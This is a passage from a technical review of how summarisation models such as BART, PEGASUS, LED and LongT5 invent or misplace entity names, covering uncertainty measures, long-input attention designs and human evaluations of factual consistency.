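Models sometimes wrote the original name anyway. In other cases, they added a first name where the document gave only a surname. In summaries by BART fine-tuned on XSum, Mikhail Gorbachev appeared 104 times and James Baker 66 times without a match in the document. These totals combine both kinds of error. Steen and Markert do not give a separate rate for restored names, so their observation shows that stored knowledge can override a name in the source, but not how often. Nan and colleagues' lenient matching would miss a restored first name, because the surname is still in the document.

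The invented names were also mostly male, although the researchers had made half of the people in each document male and half female. BART's XSum summaries contained 1,465 mentions of unmatched people identifiable as men and 212 of unmatched people identifiable as women. The documents' first names and pronouns cannot explain this imbalance. Steen and Markert attribute it partly to men dominating the news when the original articles appeared. For the same documents, BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail produced only 267 such mentions, which again suggests that fine-tuning affects how often a model adds names.

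Newer models may be less prone to override a source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five language models followed a document at least 94 per cent of the time when it was the only source of information. However, the study tested question answering, where the question directs a model to a particular fact.

### Why does a model write an improbable name?

If a name is missing from the source, a model often has many possible continuations and no good reason to prefer one. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

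H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.30 if ten are.

Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured entropy as BART and PEGASUS generated news summaries. They separated pairs of adjacent words that occurred in the article from pairs that did not. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 for existing pairs and 2.27 for new ones, roughly the difference between choosing from three and from ten equally likely tokens. On XSum, the medians were closer, at 1.20 and 1.75.

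Both models were therefore more certain when copying. But a pair of words that is not in the article can still be a faithful paraphrase, and Xu and colleagues did not check which pairs the article supported, so their result links uncertainty to new wording and only indirectly to unsupported names.

Two later studies tested the link with unsupported content, using the hallucinated passages that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked in XSum summaries. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that BART's average entropy was 3.12 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.39 at tokens outside hallucinations. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, found that Flan-T5 XL, an instruction-tuned version of T5, gave the first hallucinated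 token a probability of about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens.

In the second study, the probabilities varied widely, and Flan-T5 was scoring summaries that other models had written. Some words may have received a low probability only because Flan-T5 would have phrased the sentence differently. Both results cover all hallucinations, not just names, but they agree with the low probabilities that Cao and colleagues found for false entities with their detector. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) reports the same relationship in image captions and descriptions of tables.

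As the "UK" example showed, decoding can still choose an improbable name if every alternative is less probable. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen, using an XSum article about a footballer joining Cheltenham Town. In the reference summary, he is "striker Brian Graham", who joined on a free transfer. The article does not include his first name or position, or mention that there was no fee. BART generated a summary in which he was "midfielder Scott Graham" and had joined on loan.

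In a sample of 43 XSum summaries about player signings, all gave the player's full name and 88 per cent gave his position. A model that has learned this pattern assigns a probability of about 0.12 to leaving out the position. Suppose it assigns 0.35 to "midfielder" and divides the remaining 0.53 among other positions, none above 0.30. "Midfielder" is then the most probable choice, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

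King and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and note that real decoding is more complicated. In support, they found that BART's summaries used the most common positions even more often than the training summaries did. Van der Poel and colleagues likewise suggest that an uncertain model falls back on text that was frequent in training. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the topic of the source triggers text common for that topic, which would fit "midfielder" in an article about football. The rise in uncertainty has been measured, but this explanation of how the model then selects a name is still a hypothesis.

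Uncertainty is also an incomplete warning sign. With no article as input, BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Sadiq", and it would presumably do much the same if the article were about a different Sadiq. Strong associations, such as those between Vietnamese names and Vietnam, could likewise lead the model to add false information with high confidence.

### Would the same happen with long documents?

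All of these experiments used short inputs, mostly news articles or single paragraphs from biographies, and none tested LED or BigBird-PEGASUS. The effects of planted and swapped names probably occur in longer texts too, since LED starts from BART's weights and BigBird-PEGASUS from PEGASUS's, but their frequency could be quite different. Summaries in the long-document datasets stay closer to their sources, and PEGASUS's results suggest that a model that copies more makes fewer nationality errors.

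Truncation could make a model rely more on its training by removing a sentence it needs. Xu and Durrett gave a fine-tuned BART one sentence of an XSum article at a time and recorded the highest probability that any single sentence produced for each token of the summary. This probability was at least 0.96 for half of the tokens, so one sentence was usually enough to predict a token.

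## How do LED, BigBird and similar models read a long document?

BART and PEGASUS are limited to inputs of about 1,000 tokens, mainly because self-attention in the encoder requires so much computation. In each layer, the model scores every input token against every input token, including itself. An input of n tokens therefore needs n × n scores, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores.

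Huang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning BART on a single 10,000-token document takes 70 gigabytes of memory for the encoder's self-attention, more than the 48 gigabytes on the largest graphics card they used. Cross-attention takes only another 8 gigabytes because it scores source tokens against summary tokens, and a summary is much shorter than its source.

Sparse attention needs less computation because it calculates only some of these scores. The simplest kind is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to its neighbours. With a window of w tokens, half on each side, an input of n tokens needs about n × w scores. The table shows the number of token pairs in one layer. The window totals are below n × w because tokens near the start and end of a document have fewer neighbours.

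| Input length | Full attention | Window of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 1.05 million | 0.79 million |
| 16,384 tokens | 268 million | 16.5 million |

Sixteen times as much text therefore needs 256 times as many pairs with full attention, but only 21 times as many with the window. Long inputs still need a lot of memory. *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization* (Phang, Zhao and Liu, 2022) considers a model that reads 512 tokens in pretraining and 16,384 in fine-tuning. With full self-attention, fine-tuning would need 1,024 times as much memory as pretraining, and a design whose memory use grows in proportion to length would still need 32 times as much.

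### LED

LED's encoder uses a window of 1,024 tokens, so each token attends to 512 on either side. Information can travel further by passing from layer to layer. In the first layer, token 2,000 receives information from as far back as token 1,488. Token 1,488 receives information from token 976 in the same layer, and that information can reach token 2,000 in the second. Over the twelve layers of the large version, information can travel up to 6,144 tokens in each direction. The base version has six layers, which halves the distance.

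LED also has one global token, the marker at the start of the text. It attends to every token in the document, and every token attends to it. Any two tokens, however far apart, are therefore connected by a two-step path, but all the information on that path has to pass through a single vector.

The decoder uses full cross-attention, so it can draw on any source token, including tokens the encoder never connected with each other.

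LED's weights come from BART, which has a learned vector for each of its roughly 1,000 input positions. The model adds these vectors to the token vectors to record word order. LED starts with 16 copies of BART's set to cover 16,384 positions, so tokens 1 and 1,025 have the same position vector when fine-tuning begins. Copying preserves the order of neighbouring words except where two copies meet.

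*Longformer* tests this method on a related encoder-only model, extended from 512 to 4,096 positions. The test measured how well the model predicted masked text, in bits per character, where lower is better. The original model scored 1.85. The extended model scored 10.30 with random new position vectors and 1.96 with copied ones. After another 65,000 training steps on long documents, the version with copied vectors scored 1.71.

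LED had no such extra training because its developers considered it too expensive. It was fine-tuned directly from BART's weights. It still benefited from longer inputs on arXiv papers, where raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved its ROUGE-1 score by 2.2 points.

### BigBird-PEGASUS

BigBird's encoder combines a sliding window and global tokens with random links, through which each part of the text also attends to a few randomly chosen parts elsewhere. The idea comes from graph theory. In a random network, a short chain of links usually connects any two points, even if each point has few links. Random links could therefore carry information across a document in fewer layers than a window alone.

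In an early test, *Big Bird* compared these parts on a question-answering dataset with inputs of 512 tokens. Full attention scored 88.5, random links alone 83.0, a window alone 76.4, and random links with a window 85.1. The researchers then added global tokens to close the remaining gap with full attention.

BigBird groups adjacent tokens into blocks because graphics processors are slow at fetching scattered items from memory. Each block attends to its neighbouring blocks, the global blocks and three random ones. The decoder uses full attention because summaries are short enough that this takes little computation.

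BigBird-PEGASUS starts from PEGASUS's weights, but published descriptions differ on its input length and on whether it was pretrained further. *Longformer* gives the input length as 4,096 tokens and reports that BigBird's developers continued PEGASUS's pretraining. Phang and colleagues give 3,072 tokens and list BigBird among the models that were fine-tuned without further pretraining.

### LongT5 and PEGASUS-X

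LongT5 and PEGASUS-X were trained on long inputs before fine-tuning. Guo, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) pretrained LongT5, a version of T5, for a million steps on inputs of 4,096 tokens, using PEGASUS's task of regenerating missing sentences. They then fine-tuned it for summarisation on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens.

Each token in LongT5's encoder attends to 127 tokens on either side and to summaries of every 16-token block in the input. The model makes each summary by adding up the vectors in the block and rescaling the result, and it recomputes the summaries in every layer. An input of 16,384 tokens has 1,024 blocks, so each token attends to about 1,279 vectors, or about 21 million pairs in all. Like T5, LongT5 represents position by the distance between tokens, so it has no fixed list of positions to copy.

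PEGASUS-X, which Phang and colleagues built from PEGASUS, divides the input into blocks of 512 tokens. Each token attends only to tokens in its own block and to 128 global tokens. If the block boundaries were the same in every layer, information could pass between blocks only through the global tokens, so PEGASUS-X shifts the boundaries by half a block in every second layer.

They tested both features in smaller models with blocks of 64 tokens, using the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores. On GovReport, isolated blocks scored 36.0. The score rose to 36.7 with shifted boundaries, 36.5 with global tokens, and 38.1 with both. Better connections between distant parts of a document thus modestly improved word overlap with the reference.

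Phang and colleagues pretrained PEGASUS-X for another 300,000 steps on inputs of 4,096 tokens, then fine-tuned it on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens.

### HEPOS

LED, BigBird-PEGASUS, LongT5 and PEGASUS-X all keep full cross-attention, which takes up a larger share of the memory once the encoder's attention is sparse. Huang and colleagues' method, HEPOS, makes cross-attention sparse as well.

A transformer layer performs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In HEPOS, each cross-attention head reads only every fourth source token, and the heads start at different positions, so one reads tokens 1, 5, 9 and so on, while the next reads 2, 6, 10 and so on. Together the heads cover the whole source, using a quarter of the memory that full cross-attention needs.

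The researchers added HEPOS to BART along with a sparse encoder, in which each block of text attends to itself and to another block that the model learns to select. On the same graphics card, this encoder could handle 5,120 tokens with full cross-attention and 10,240 with HEPOS. Any loss in quality was small. With 1,024-token inputs and a full-attention encoder, HEPOS lowered ROUGE-L on GovReport from 50.14 to 48.51 but raised it on PubMed from 40.26 to 40.69.

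| Model | Encoder attention | Cross-attention | Starting weights | Long pretraining | Longest summarisation input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | Window, one global token | Full | BART | No | 16,384 |
| BigBird-PEGASUS | Window, global and random blocks | Full | PEGASUS | Accounts differ | 3,072 or 4,096 |
| LongT5 | Window, summaries of 16-token blocks | Full | None | Yes | 16,384 |
| PEGASUS-X | Shifted blocks, 128 global tokens | Full | PEGASUS | Yes | 16,384 |
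| BART with HEPOS | Own block and a selected block | Every fourth token per head | BART | No | 10,240 |

### Following one name through a long report

Suppose an audit report names the Northfield Transit Authority once, on page 1, and calls it "the agency" from then on. The finding that the agency had not inspected a bridge for six years appears on page 30. A good summary of this finding would use the agency's name. If each page has 500 tokens, the name and the finding are about 14,500 tokens apart.

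A model could connect the finding on page 30 to the agency's name on page 1 in two ways. The encoder could carry information between the pages, so that the vector for "agency" on page 30 already indicates which agency it is. Otherwise, the decoder has to match the finding to the name as it generates the summary. If neither happens, the sentence still needs a subject, and the decoder may supply a likely one, such as the Federal Transit Administration. That name would be an unsupported entity if the report never mentioned it, and an intrinsic hallucination if it did.

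Some of the models would stop reading before page 30: BART on page 3, BigBird-PEGASUS on page 7 or 9, and BART with HEPOS on page 21. Any mention of a missed inspection in their summaries would be a guess, whichever agency it named.

LED would read page 30, but its attention windows could not pass information about a name on page 1 that far. The information would move 512 tokens per layer, so it would need 29 layers to reach page 30. The large version has 12, which would take it to about page 13. The only other path through the encoder is the global start token, whose single vector also has to represent the rest of the document.

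PEGASUS-X has the same difficulty. Shifting the block boundaries moves information about 256 tokens per layer, so the name would need 57 layers. The model would have to pass it through its 128 global tokens instead, which can hold more information than LED's single global token.

In LongT5, the word "agency" on page 30 can attend directly, in one layer, to a summary of the 16-token block that contains the name. But the summary blends the name with the other words in the block, so the model might retain that the block mentions a transit body without retaining which one.

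HEPOS would add a different risk if the finding were on page 20, within its limit. It would split a name of several tokens among heads, so no single head could attend to all of it. The model combines the heads' outputs afterwards and may recover the full name, but a rare name split into many tokens would probably be the hardest to recover.

This account of where the link breaks is a hypothesis based on the models' designs. The closest evidence comes from question answering. *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models* (Ivgi, Shaham and Berant, 2022) tests SLED, which cuts a document into overlapping chunks, runs each through BART's encoder separately, and gives all the results to the decoder. The encoder cannot connect distant chunks, so the decoder must. The researchers acknowledge that this could fail when a passage uses "they" for people named several chapters earlier.

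To see whether the decoder could make such connections, they used questions that require facts from two paragraphs and set the chunk length to 128 tokens to keep those facts apart. SLED scored 76.5, close to the 78.6 of an ordinary BART that could connect the paragraphs in its encoder. It did much better than a BART model that received only the paragraph with the answer, so the decoder must have combined information from both.

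This suggests that the decoder could link page 30 to page 1, but the test was easier in two respects. The inputs all fitted within 1,024 tokens, and the researchers attached the question to every chunk, which helped the encoder identify relevant text. Performance fell significantly without the question in each chunk, and a summariser usually has no question to use.

LED's results in the same test suggest that it passes information poorly through windows. LED did slightly better than SLED when every question token was global, but its score dropped sharply with no global tokens, even though its layers could in principle pass information well beyond a single window. For summarisation, LED uses only the start marker as a global token, which is closer to the setup with none.

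How often a link breaks also depends on how often a document repeats its names. *Longformer* reports a test on OntoNotes, a dataset for working out which expressions refer to the same thing. A model that read longer passages scored 78.6, while one that processed smaller pieces separately scored 78.4. The researchers found that mentions of the same thing were usually close together, so even the second model could link them. An audit report that repeats "Northfield Transit Authority" in every chapter would pose little difficulty, since the name would never be far from "the agency".

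### Does pretraining on long text help?

*SCROLLS* (2022) introduced a benchmark of seven long-text datasets and used it to compare BART with LED. Three of the datasets involve summarisation, including GovReport, and the other four involve answering questions or judging whether a contract supports a statement. The overall score averages ROUGE for the summaries with word overlap or exact matches for the answers, so it does not measure hallucination.

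The table shows average scores for the base-sized models. Ivgi and colleagues later reran some of these models and took LongT5's score from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Model | Input limit (tokens) | *SCROLLS* | Ivgi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1,024 | 29.01 | 30.6 |
| LED | 1,024 | 27.06 | – |
| LED | 4,096 | 28.30 | – |
| LED | 16,384 | 29.16 | 33.6 |
| BART with SLED | 16,384 | – | 35.4 |
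| LongT5 | 16,384 | – | 38.2 |

In the original comparison, BART beat LED by almost two points when both read 1,024 tokens, and LED needed 16 times as much text to match BART's score. *SCROLLS* suggests that LED was poorly adapted to its task because it had BART's weights but no pretraining on long text, so it had to adapt to windowed attention and longer inputs during fine-tuning. LED's clearest wins at 16,384 tokens support this explanation, since they came on GovReport and NarrativeQA, the two datasets with the most training examples.

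The window itself may also have contributed. Even at 1,024 tokens, LED computes only about three quarters of the pairs that BART does. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss when they replaced the full attention in BART's encoder with a 256-token window and kept the input at 1,024 tokens. ROUGE-1 fell from 52.83 to 50.78 on GovReport and from 45.36 to 42.74 on PubMed. Their model had not been pretrained with windowed attention either, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the window from the effect of the missing pretraining.

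Ivgi and colleagues got a much higher score for LED, which suggests that training choices mattered too. They attribute the improvement to making every question token global, whereas the original test made only the first token of the input global. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LED's ROUGE-1 score also rose on a dataset of television scripts that has no questions, from 24.2 to 30.0, almost equal to BART's 30.1. They also tried nine training settings for each model on each dataset, which probably helped. They did not repeat the comparison at 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear how much of the original two-point gap would remain.

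SLED's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model needs pretraining on long text. It used BART's weights without this pretraining and still beat LED by 1.8 points. Unlike LED, SLED restarts the position numbering in each chunk, so BART receives only positions it was trained on. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that LED needs many long examples to adjust its copied position vectors, and found that LED did worst on the smaller datasets.

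Phang and colleagues tested copied position vectors in a model pretrained on inputs of 512 tokens and fine-tuned on inputs of 2,048. Its average ROUGE on GovReport was 24.2 with copied vectors and 25.6 with vectors calculated from a fixed formula, which works for any length. On arXiv the difference was only 0.2. Copying may explain some of LED's weakness, at least when the input is much longer than in pretraining.

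LongT5's score of 38.2 fits the long-pretraining explanation but does little to confirm it, because LongT5 has more parameters than LED (220 million compared with 162 million) and a different pretraining task, attention pattern and treatment of position. A larger BART with SLED reached 38.0 without long pretraining.

Phang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with PEGASUS-X by fine-tuning the base model with the new attention pattern, both with and without the extra pretraining on long inputs. The scores are again geometric means of ROUGE.

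| Base model | arXiv | PubMed | BigPatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, original attention | 29.2 | 31.9 | 40.9 |
| New attention, no long pretraining | 34.4 | 35.2 | 47.7 |
| New attention and long pretraining | 36.1 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

Long pretraining improved all three scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points. The change that let the model read longer inputs had a larger effect, and it worked without long pretraining. But the model with long pretraining also received more training overall, which could account for part of its advantage.

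In a separate experiment, Phang and colleagues pretrained every model on 131 billion tokens. Models that saw long inputs for half of those tokens scored 30.9 on arXiv and 38.7 on GovReport, only a few tenths of a point above the 30.5 and 38.4 of models that saw only short inputs. Using only long inputs lowered the scores to 29.8 and 37.9, perhaps because the model completed far fewer training steps. However, PEGASUS-X does not use copied position vectors, and Phang and colleagues note that models that do, such as LED, may need long pretraining more.

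## Do architecture and input length change the error rate?

Most comparisons of long-input models use ROUGE, which cannot show whether longer input reduces hallucination. Checking long summaries by hand is slow and expensive. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested models on long summaries and found that 73 per cent had no human evaluation.

Huang et al. and Koh et al. used human judges to compare models with different input limits. In both studies, models that read further into the document generally made errors less often, but neither study counted unsupported entities.

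### Does a model fabricate less when it reads more?

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BART that read 1,024, 5,120 and 10,240 tokens. Two fluent English speakers checked summaries of 50 GovReport documents and 50 PubMed papers, sentence by sentence, for three types of error. Hallucination here means only fabricated content. Deletion is the loss of an entity, event or clause that the sentence needed. False concatenation joins material from different places in the source and changes its meaning. A sentence counted as having an error if either speaker marked one.

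| Dataset | Input limit (tokens) | Hallucination (% of sentences) | Deletion (%) | False concatenation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 1,024 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| GovReport | 5,120 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| GovReport | 10,240 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| PubMed | 1,024 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| PubMed | 5,120 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| PubMed | 10,240 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |

On PubMed, hallucination fell by three quarters when the input limit rose from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The average PubMed paper has about 3,000 words, so 5,120 tokens would cover most or all of it. This may be why doubling the limit to 10,240 tokens made little further difference.

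The GovReport result is harder to explain, because the 10,240-token model's hallucination rate was no lower than the 5,120-token model's. The average GovReport document has over 9,000 words, so the 10,240-token model read much more text. But it also used HEPOS, the sparse form of cross-attention. When Huang and colleagues added HEPOS to the same encoder with 1,024-token inputs, ROUGE-1 on GovReport fell from 53.0 to 51.3. The weaker cross-attention may have offset some of the benefit of the extra text.

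The two longer-input models also used a sparse encoder, while the 1,024-token model used full attention, but this difference probably matters less than input length. When both encoders read 1,024 tokens, their ROUGE-1 scores were almost the same, at 53.0 for sparse and 52.8 for full attention on GovReport, and 45.1 and 45.4 on PubMed. The improvement on PubMed therefore probably came from the additional text. The judges did not compare the two encoders at equal length, so there is no direct evidence about their hallucination rates.

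The improvement was clearest in sentences about results, conclusions and recommendations, which usually come late in a document, as one would expect if a model given only the beginning fills in the rest without support from the text. Huang and colleagues give an example of fabrication from the summary of a PubMed paper describing 3,969 operations for urinary stones. The 1,024-token model's summary gave a mean patient age of 6.5 years, a mean follow-up of 12.5 months and a stone-free rate of 100 per cent.

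The invented details in that summary are numbers, and Huang and colleagues found that the 1,024-token model often invented numbers. Their hallucination rate counts invented numbers, names and claims together, so it could have fallen from 20.1 to 3.5 per cent while the rate of unsupported entities changed much less.

Automatic scores showed smaller differences. One of Huang and colleagues' metrics hides names, events, dates and numbers in the reference summary. A question-answering model fills each gap once from the source and once from the generated summary, and the score measures how well the two answers agree. The score rose from 31.5 to 34.8 on PubMed and from 42.7 to 44.3 on GovReport between the shortest and longest input limits. FactCC gave the longest-input model a lower score on PubMed, 71.9 against 74.6. This is weak evidence against the human result, because FactCC's correlation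 with the judges' error counts on PubMed was only −0.14.

### BART and PEGASUS with three input limits

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS with input limits of roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Half of the versions received the start of the document, and the other half received sentences chosen from anywhere in it using the reference summary. This made 12 versions each for arXiv and GovReport.

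All 12 versions summarised the same 17 documents from their dataset, so differences between documents cannot explain differences between versions. Three annotators judged 408 summaries for relevance and factual consistency, the same summaries that Koh and colleagues used to test metrics. One annotator had worked for years in accounting and finance, and the other two were doctoral students in public health and computer science.

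On average, 35 per cent of the arXiv summaries and 81 per cent of the GovReport summaries were factually inconsistent with their source. The lowest rate on arXiv was 21 per cent, for PEGASUS given the first 8,000 tokens. On GovReport it was 60 per cent, for PEGASUS given 1,000 tokens of selected sentences. Koh and colleagues conclude that none of these models was ready for practical use.

The rankings of individual versions are much less certain than the averages. Each version generated only 17 summaries per dataset, so one summary changes its error rate by about 6 percentage points. If four of the 17 summaries contain errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 7 to 50 per cent. The overall arXiv average of 35 per cent is well inside that range.

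The consistency score is the percentage of sentences that agree with the source. To estimate how input length affects it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the three limits. The table shows the line's slope, in percentage points per additional 1,000 tokens.

| Model and input | Relevance, arXiv | Consistency, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
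| BART, start of document | +2.78** | +1.98* | +3.03** | +1.03 |
| PEGASUS, start of document | +0.31 | +0.81 | +1.95** | +0.67 |
| BART, picked sentences | −0.52 | −0.29 | −0.61 | +0.03 |
| PEGASUS, picked sentences | +0.13 | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

*\* p < 0.05; \*\* p < 0.001*

Only BART on arXiv became significantly more consistent as input length increased. Its slope of 1.98 implies a large gain, about 14 points between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. But the table contains eight tests of consistency. If the tests were independent and input length had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would still be about one in three.

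The other three slopes for models reading from the start are also positive, and Huang and colleagues' results are in the same direction. A real benefit is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. Seventeen documents are too few to rule out moderate gains in the non-significant cases.

In the lower half of the table, where models received picked sentences, raising the input limit did not significantly change relevance or consistency. Even the 1,000-token version had much of the content it needed, and a higher limit mostly added less useful text. Koh and colleagues infer that models reading from the start gain relevance from longer input mainly because truncation removes less of what they need. The same may be true of consistency. If so, longer input helps only when the added text contains something the summary needs.

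Architecture also changed with length in this study. The 1,000-token versions used the original full attention, while the longer ones used Longformer's windowed attention and copied position vectors. Some of the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens could therefore come from the change in architecture.

PEGASUS made fewer factual errors than BART in most settings, although their ROUGE scores were often close. With the first 8,000 tokens of an arXiv paper as input, ROUGE-1 was 46.9 for PEGASUS and 46.6 for BART. Koh and colleagues attribute PEGASUS's fewer errors to its pretraining task of regenerating missing sentences. But PEGASUS was also pretrained on different text, and it may have copied more from the source, as it did in the test of nationality errors.

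### Which of these errors involve names?

Koh and colleagues' annotators sorted errors into seven types. Three can involve an unsupported entity: entity errors, out-of-article errors, and circumstance errors. A circumstance error gives the wrong details of an event, such as where or when it happened. The other four are wrong predicates (such as an incorrect verb), wrong references (such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person), wrong links between statements, and grammar so poor that the sentence is unreadable.

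None of the three types corresponds exactly to an unsupported entity. In the audit report about Port Ansley, the Northfield Transit Authority hires Delmar Engineering to rebuild a bridge, and the Kessler Foundation pays for the work. The table gives made-up examples of errors that a summary of the report might contain.

| Sentence in the summary | Likely error type | Unsupported entity? |
|---|---|---|
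| Delmar Engineering is paying for the bridge. | Entity | No |
| Canada is paying for the bridge. | Entity | Yes |
| Delmar Engineering will rebuild a bridge in Toronto. | Circumstance | Yes |
| Residents have welcomed the plan. | Out of article | No |
| The European Union has welcomed the plan. | Out of article | Yes |

The study therefore gives good evidence that these models often misreport long documents, but it cannot show how often they add unsupported names. A model could also make fewer entity errors without adding fewer unsupported names, if it got better at using the document's own names correctly.

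Entity, circumstance and reference errors were much less common on arXiv than on GovReport. Koh and colleagues attribute this to how the datasets were prepared, since the arXiv dataset's builders cleaned its papers more heavily, while GovReport documents stay close to the originals. PEGASUS did better than BART mostly because it made fewer entity, reference, predicate and grammar errors. Koh and colleagues released the annotated summaries, so other researchers can count the unsupported entities in them.

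### Why picking out sentences can add errors

A system can shorten the document instead of making the model read more. It selects the sentences that seem most important and passes only those to the summariser, so BART or PEGASUS can use content from any page with its attention mechanism unchanged.

Koh and colleagues tested a nearly ideal version of this approach. In both training and testing, they repeatedly added whichever source sentence most increased ROUGE-2 against the reference summary, until they reached the input limit. A real system has no reference summary, so its developers train a separate model to imitate such choices. Koh and colleagues wanted to show how well the approach could work if that model were perfect.

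With 1,000 tokens of input, using selected sentences raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 43.8 to 50.4 on arXiv and from 56.6 to 63.1 on GovReport. Human judges also generally found the summaries more relevant, though BART's gain in relevance on arXiv was not significant. But the summaries were often less consistent with the source than those from models given the start of the document.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coherence between the selected sentences. Suppose the audit report says on page 3 that the Federal Transit Administration sets standards for inspections, and on page 30 that "the agency" had not inspected a bridge for six years. The pages in between make clear that the agency is the Northfield Transit Authority. If the selection keeps both sentences but drops those pages, "the agency" naturally reads as the Federal Transit Administration, and a summary based on that reading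 would be relevant but wrong.

Models given selected sentences made more linking errors, which supports this explanation. In the example, both agencies appear in the report, so the mistake would be an intrinsic hallucination and precision-source would not fall. Selection could even reduce the number of unsupported entities, because the model receives more of the names it needs, but it could also make the model more likely to attach those names to the wrong events. Nobody has tested this directly.

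Selecting sentences from a document before summarising it does not always reduce consistency. On GovReport, the version with the fewest faulty summaries was based on PEGASUS and took selected sentences as input. Koh and colleagues suggest that pretraining on documents with sentences removed may help a model handle disconnected text. Krishna and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words, and found that human judges rated BART's summaries as more faithful when a retrieval system had selected the input sentences from the story.

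### LED and BigBird-PEGASUS on the same papers

In their earlier survey, Koh and colleagues compared BART, LED, PEGASUS and BigBird-PEGASUS on arXiv, along with two versions of BART that used a trained sentence selector. Their table lists ROUGE-1, the share of a paper's sections that the summary covers, and a coherence score, computed with a language model, for whether each sentence follows naturally from the one before.

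| Model | Input limit (tokens) | ROUGE-1 | Sections covered (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1,024 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 0.851 |
| LED | 4,096 | 46.3 | 36.1 | 0.855 |
| LED | 16,384 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 0.877 |
| PEGASUS | 1,024 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 0.863 |
| BigBird-PEGASUS | 4,096 | 46.2 | 35.9 | 0.869 |
| BART with selection | 1,024 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 0.812 |
| BART with selection | 4,096 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 0.835 |

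At 4,096 tokens, LED and BigBird-PEGASUS were almost equal on all three measures, despite their different attention patterns and starting weights. Extending LED's limit to 16,384 tokens raised the share of sections covered by 7 points but hardly changed ROUGE-1. For these measures, the input limit seems to matter more than the choice between the two designs.

The versions with a selector had the highest ROUGE-1 scores but the lowest coherence. The survey suggests their coherence was low because the selector and the summariser were trained separately and because the selected sentences may have been out of order. This incoherence resembles the linking errors in the later human evaluation.

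None of these measures shows how often the models invent names. Koh and colleagues tried to assess factual consistency with an entailment model, but it could barely distinguish between summaries, so they left it out. A summary that covers more sections will usually mention more entities, which gives the model more chances to get them right or wrong.

### Copying, summary length and dataset

A model can reduce its error rate by copying. Huang and colleagues also used a version of BART with an input limit of 7,168 tokens to summarise the paper on urinary stones. Its summary copies long passages word for word, including the success rates of four procedures. It is much more accurate than the summary with the invented follow-up period, but this may be because it paraphrases less. Huang and colleagues did not report whether longer inputs led to more copying in general.

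Krishna and colleagues compared LongT5 with BigBird-PEGASUS on PubMed and tried to control for copying. By default, 87 per cent of the adjacent word pairs in LongT5's summaries came from the source, compared with 74 per cent for BigBird-PEGASUS and 54 per cent for the papers' own abstracts. Human judges rated LongT5's summaries as more faithful than the abstracts, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to this copying.

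For half of the summaries, the models were prevented from copying any run of six words or word pieces, which reduced the overlap to about 54 per cent. The human abstracts then ranked first, LongT5 second and BigBird-PEGASUS third, so LongT5's advantage over BigBird-PEGASUS does not depend entirely on copying.

The comparison is small, with 40 model-written summaries of 20 papers according to *LongDocFACTScore*, or about ten per model in each condition. The models also differ in size, pretraining and attention, so it is unclear which feature made LongT5 more faithful. The judges scored clauses, and Krishna and colleagues write that they did not check individual entities because the cost would have been prohibitive.

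Summary length affects any figure that counts whole summaries. If each sentence has an independent probability p of containing an error, the probability that a summary of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Of Koh and colleagues' 408 summaries, 35 per cent of those for arXiv and 81 per cent of those for GovReport contained an error. The summaries average about ten sentences, but the GovReport ones were probably longer than the arXiv ones. Suppose GovReport summaries averaged 14 sentences and arXiv summaries six. If 7 per cent of sentences were wrong in both datasets, 35 per cent of arXiv summaries and 64 per cent of GovReport summaries would contain an error. Length alone would then account for well over half of the gap. To reach 81 per cent, about 11 per cent of GovReport sentences would have to be wrong.

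Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting rates per sentence. The regression on input limits mostly avoids it too, because it uses the percentage of consistent sentences and compares versions on the same documents.

Differences between datasets can be larger than any effect of input length measured so far. Xiao and Carenini showed that PEGASUS's precision-source ranged from 41 per cent on XSum to 90 per cent on CNN/DailyMail. Both datasets consist of short news articles, so document length cannot explain that gap. Comparing a short-input model on news with a long-input model on research papers therefore gives almost no evidence about the effect of architecture.

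Longer documents also give a model more real names to put in the wrong place. Xiao and Carenini counted an average of 28 entities in an XSum article and 158 in an arXiv paper, but only six in an arXiv abstract.

### Has anyone compared the models by counting names?

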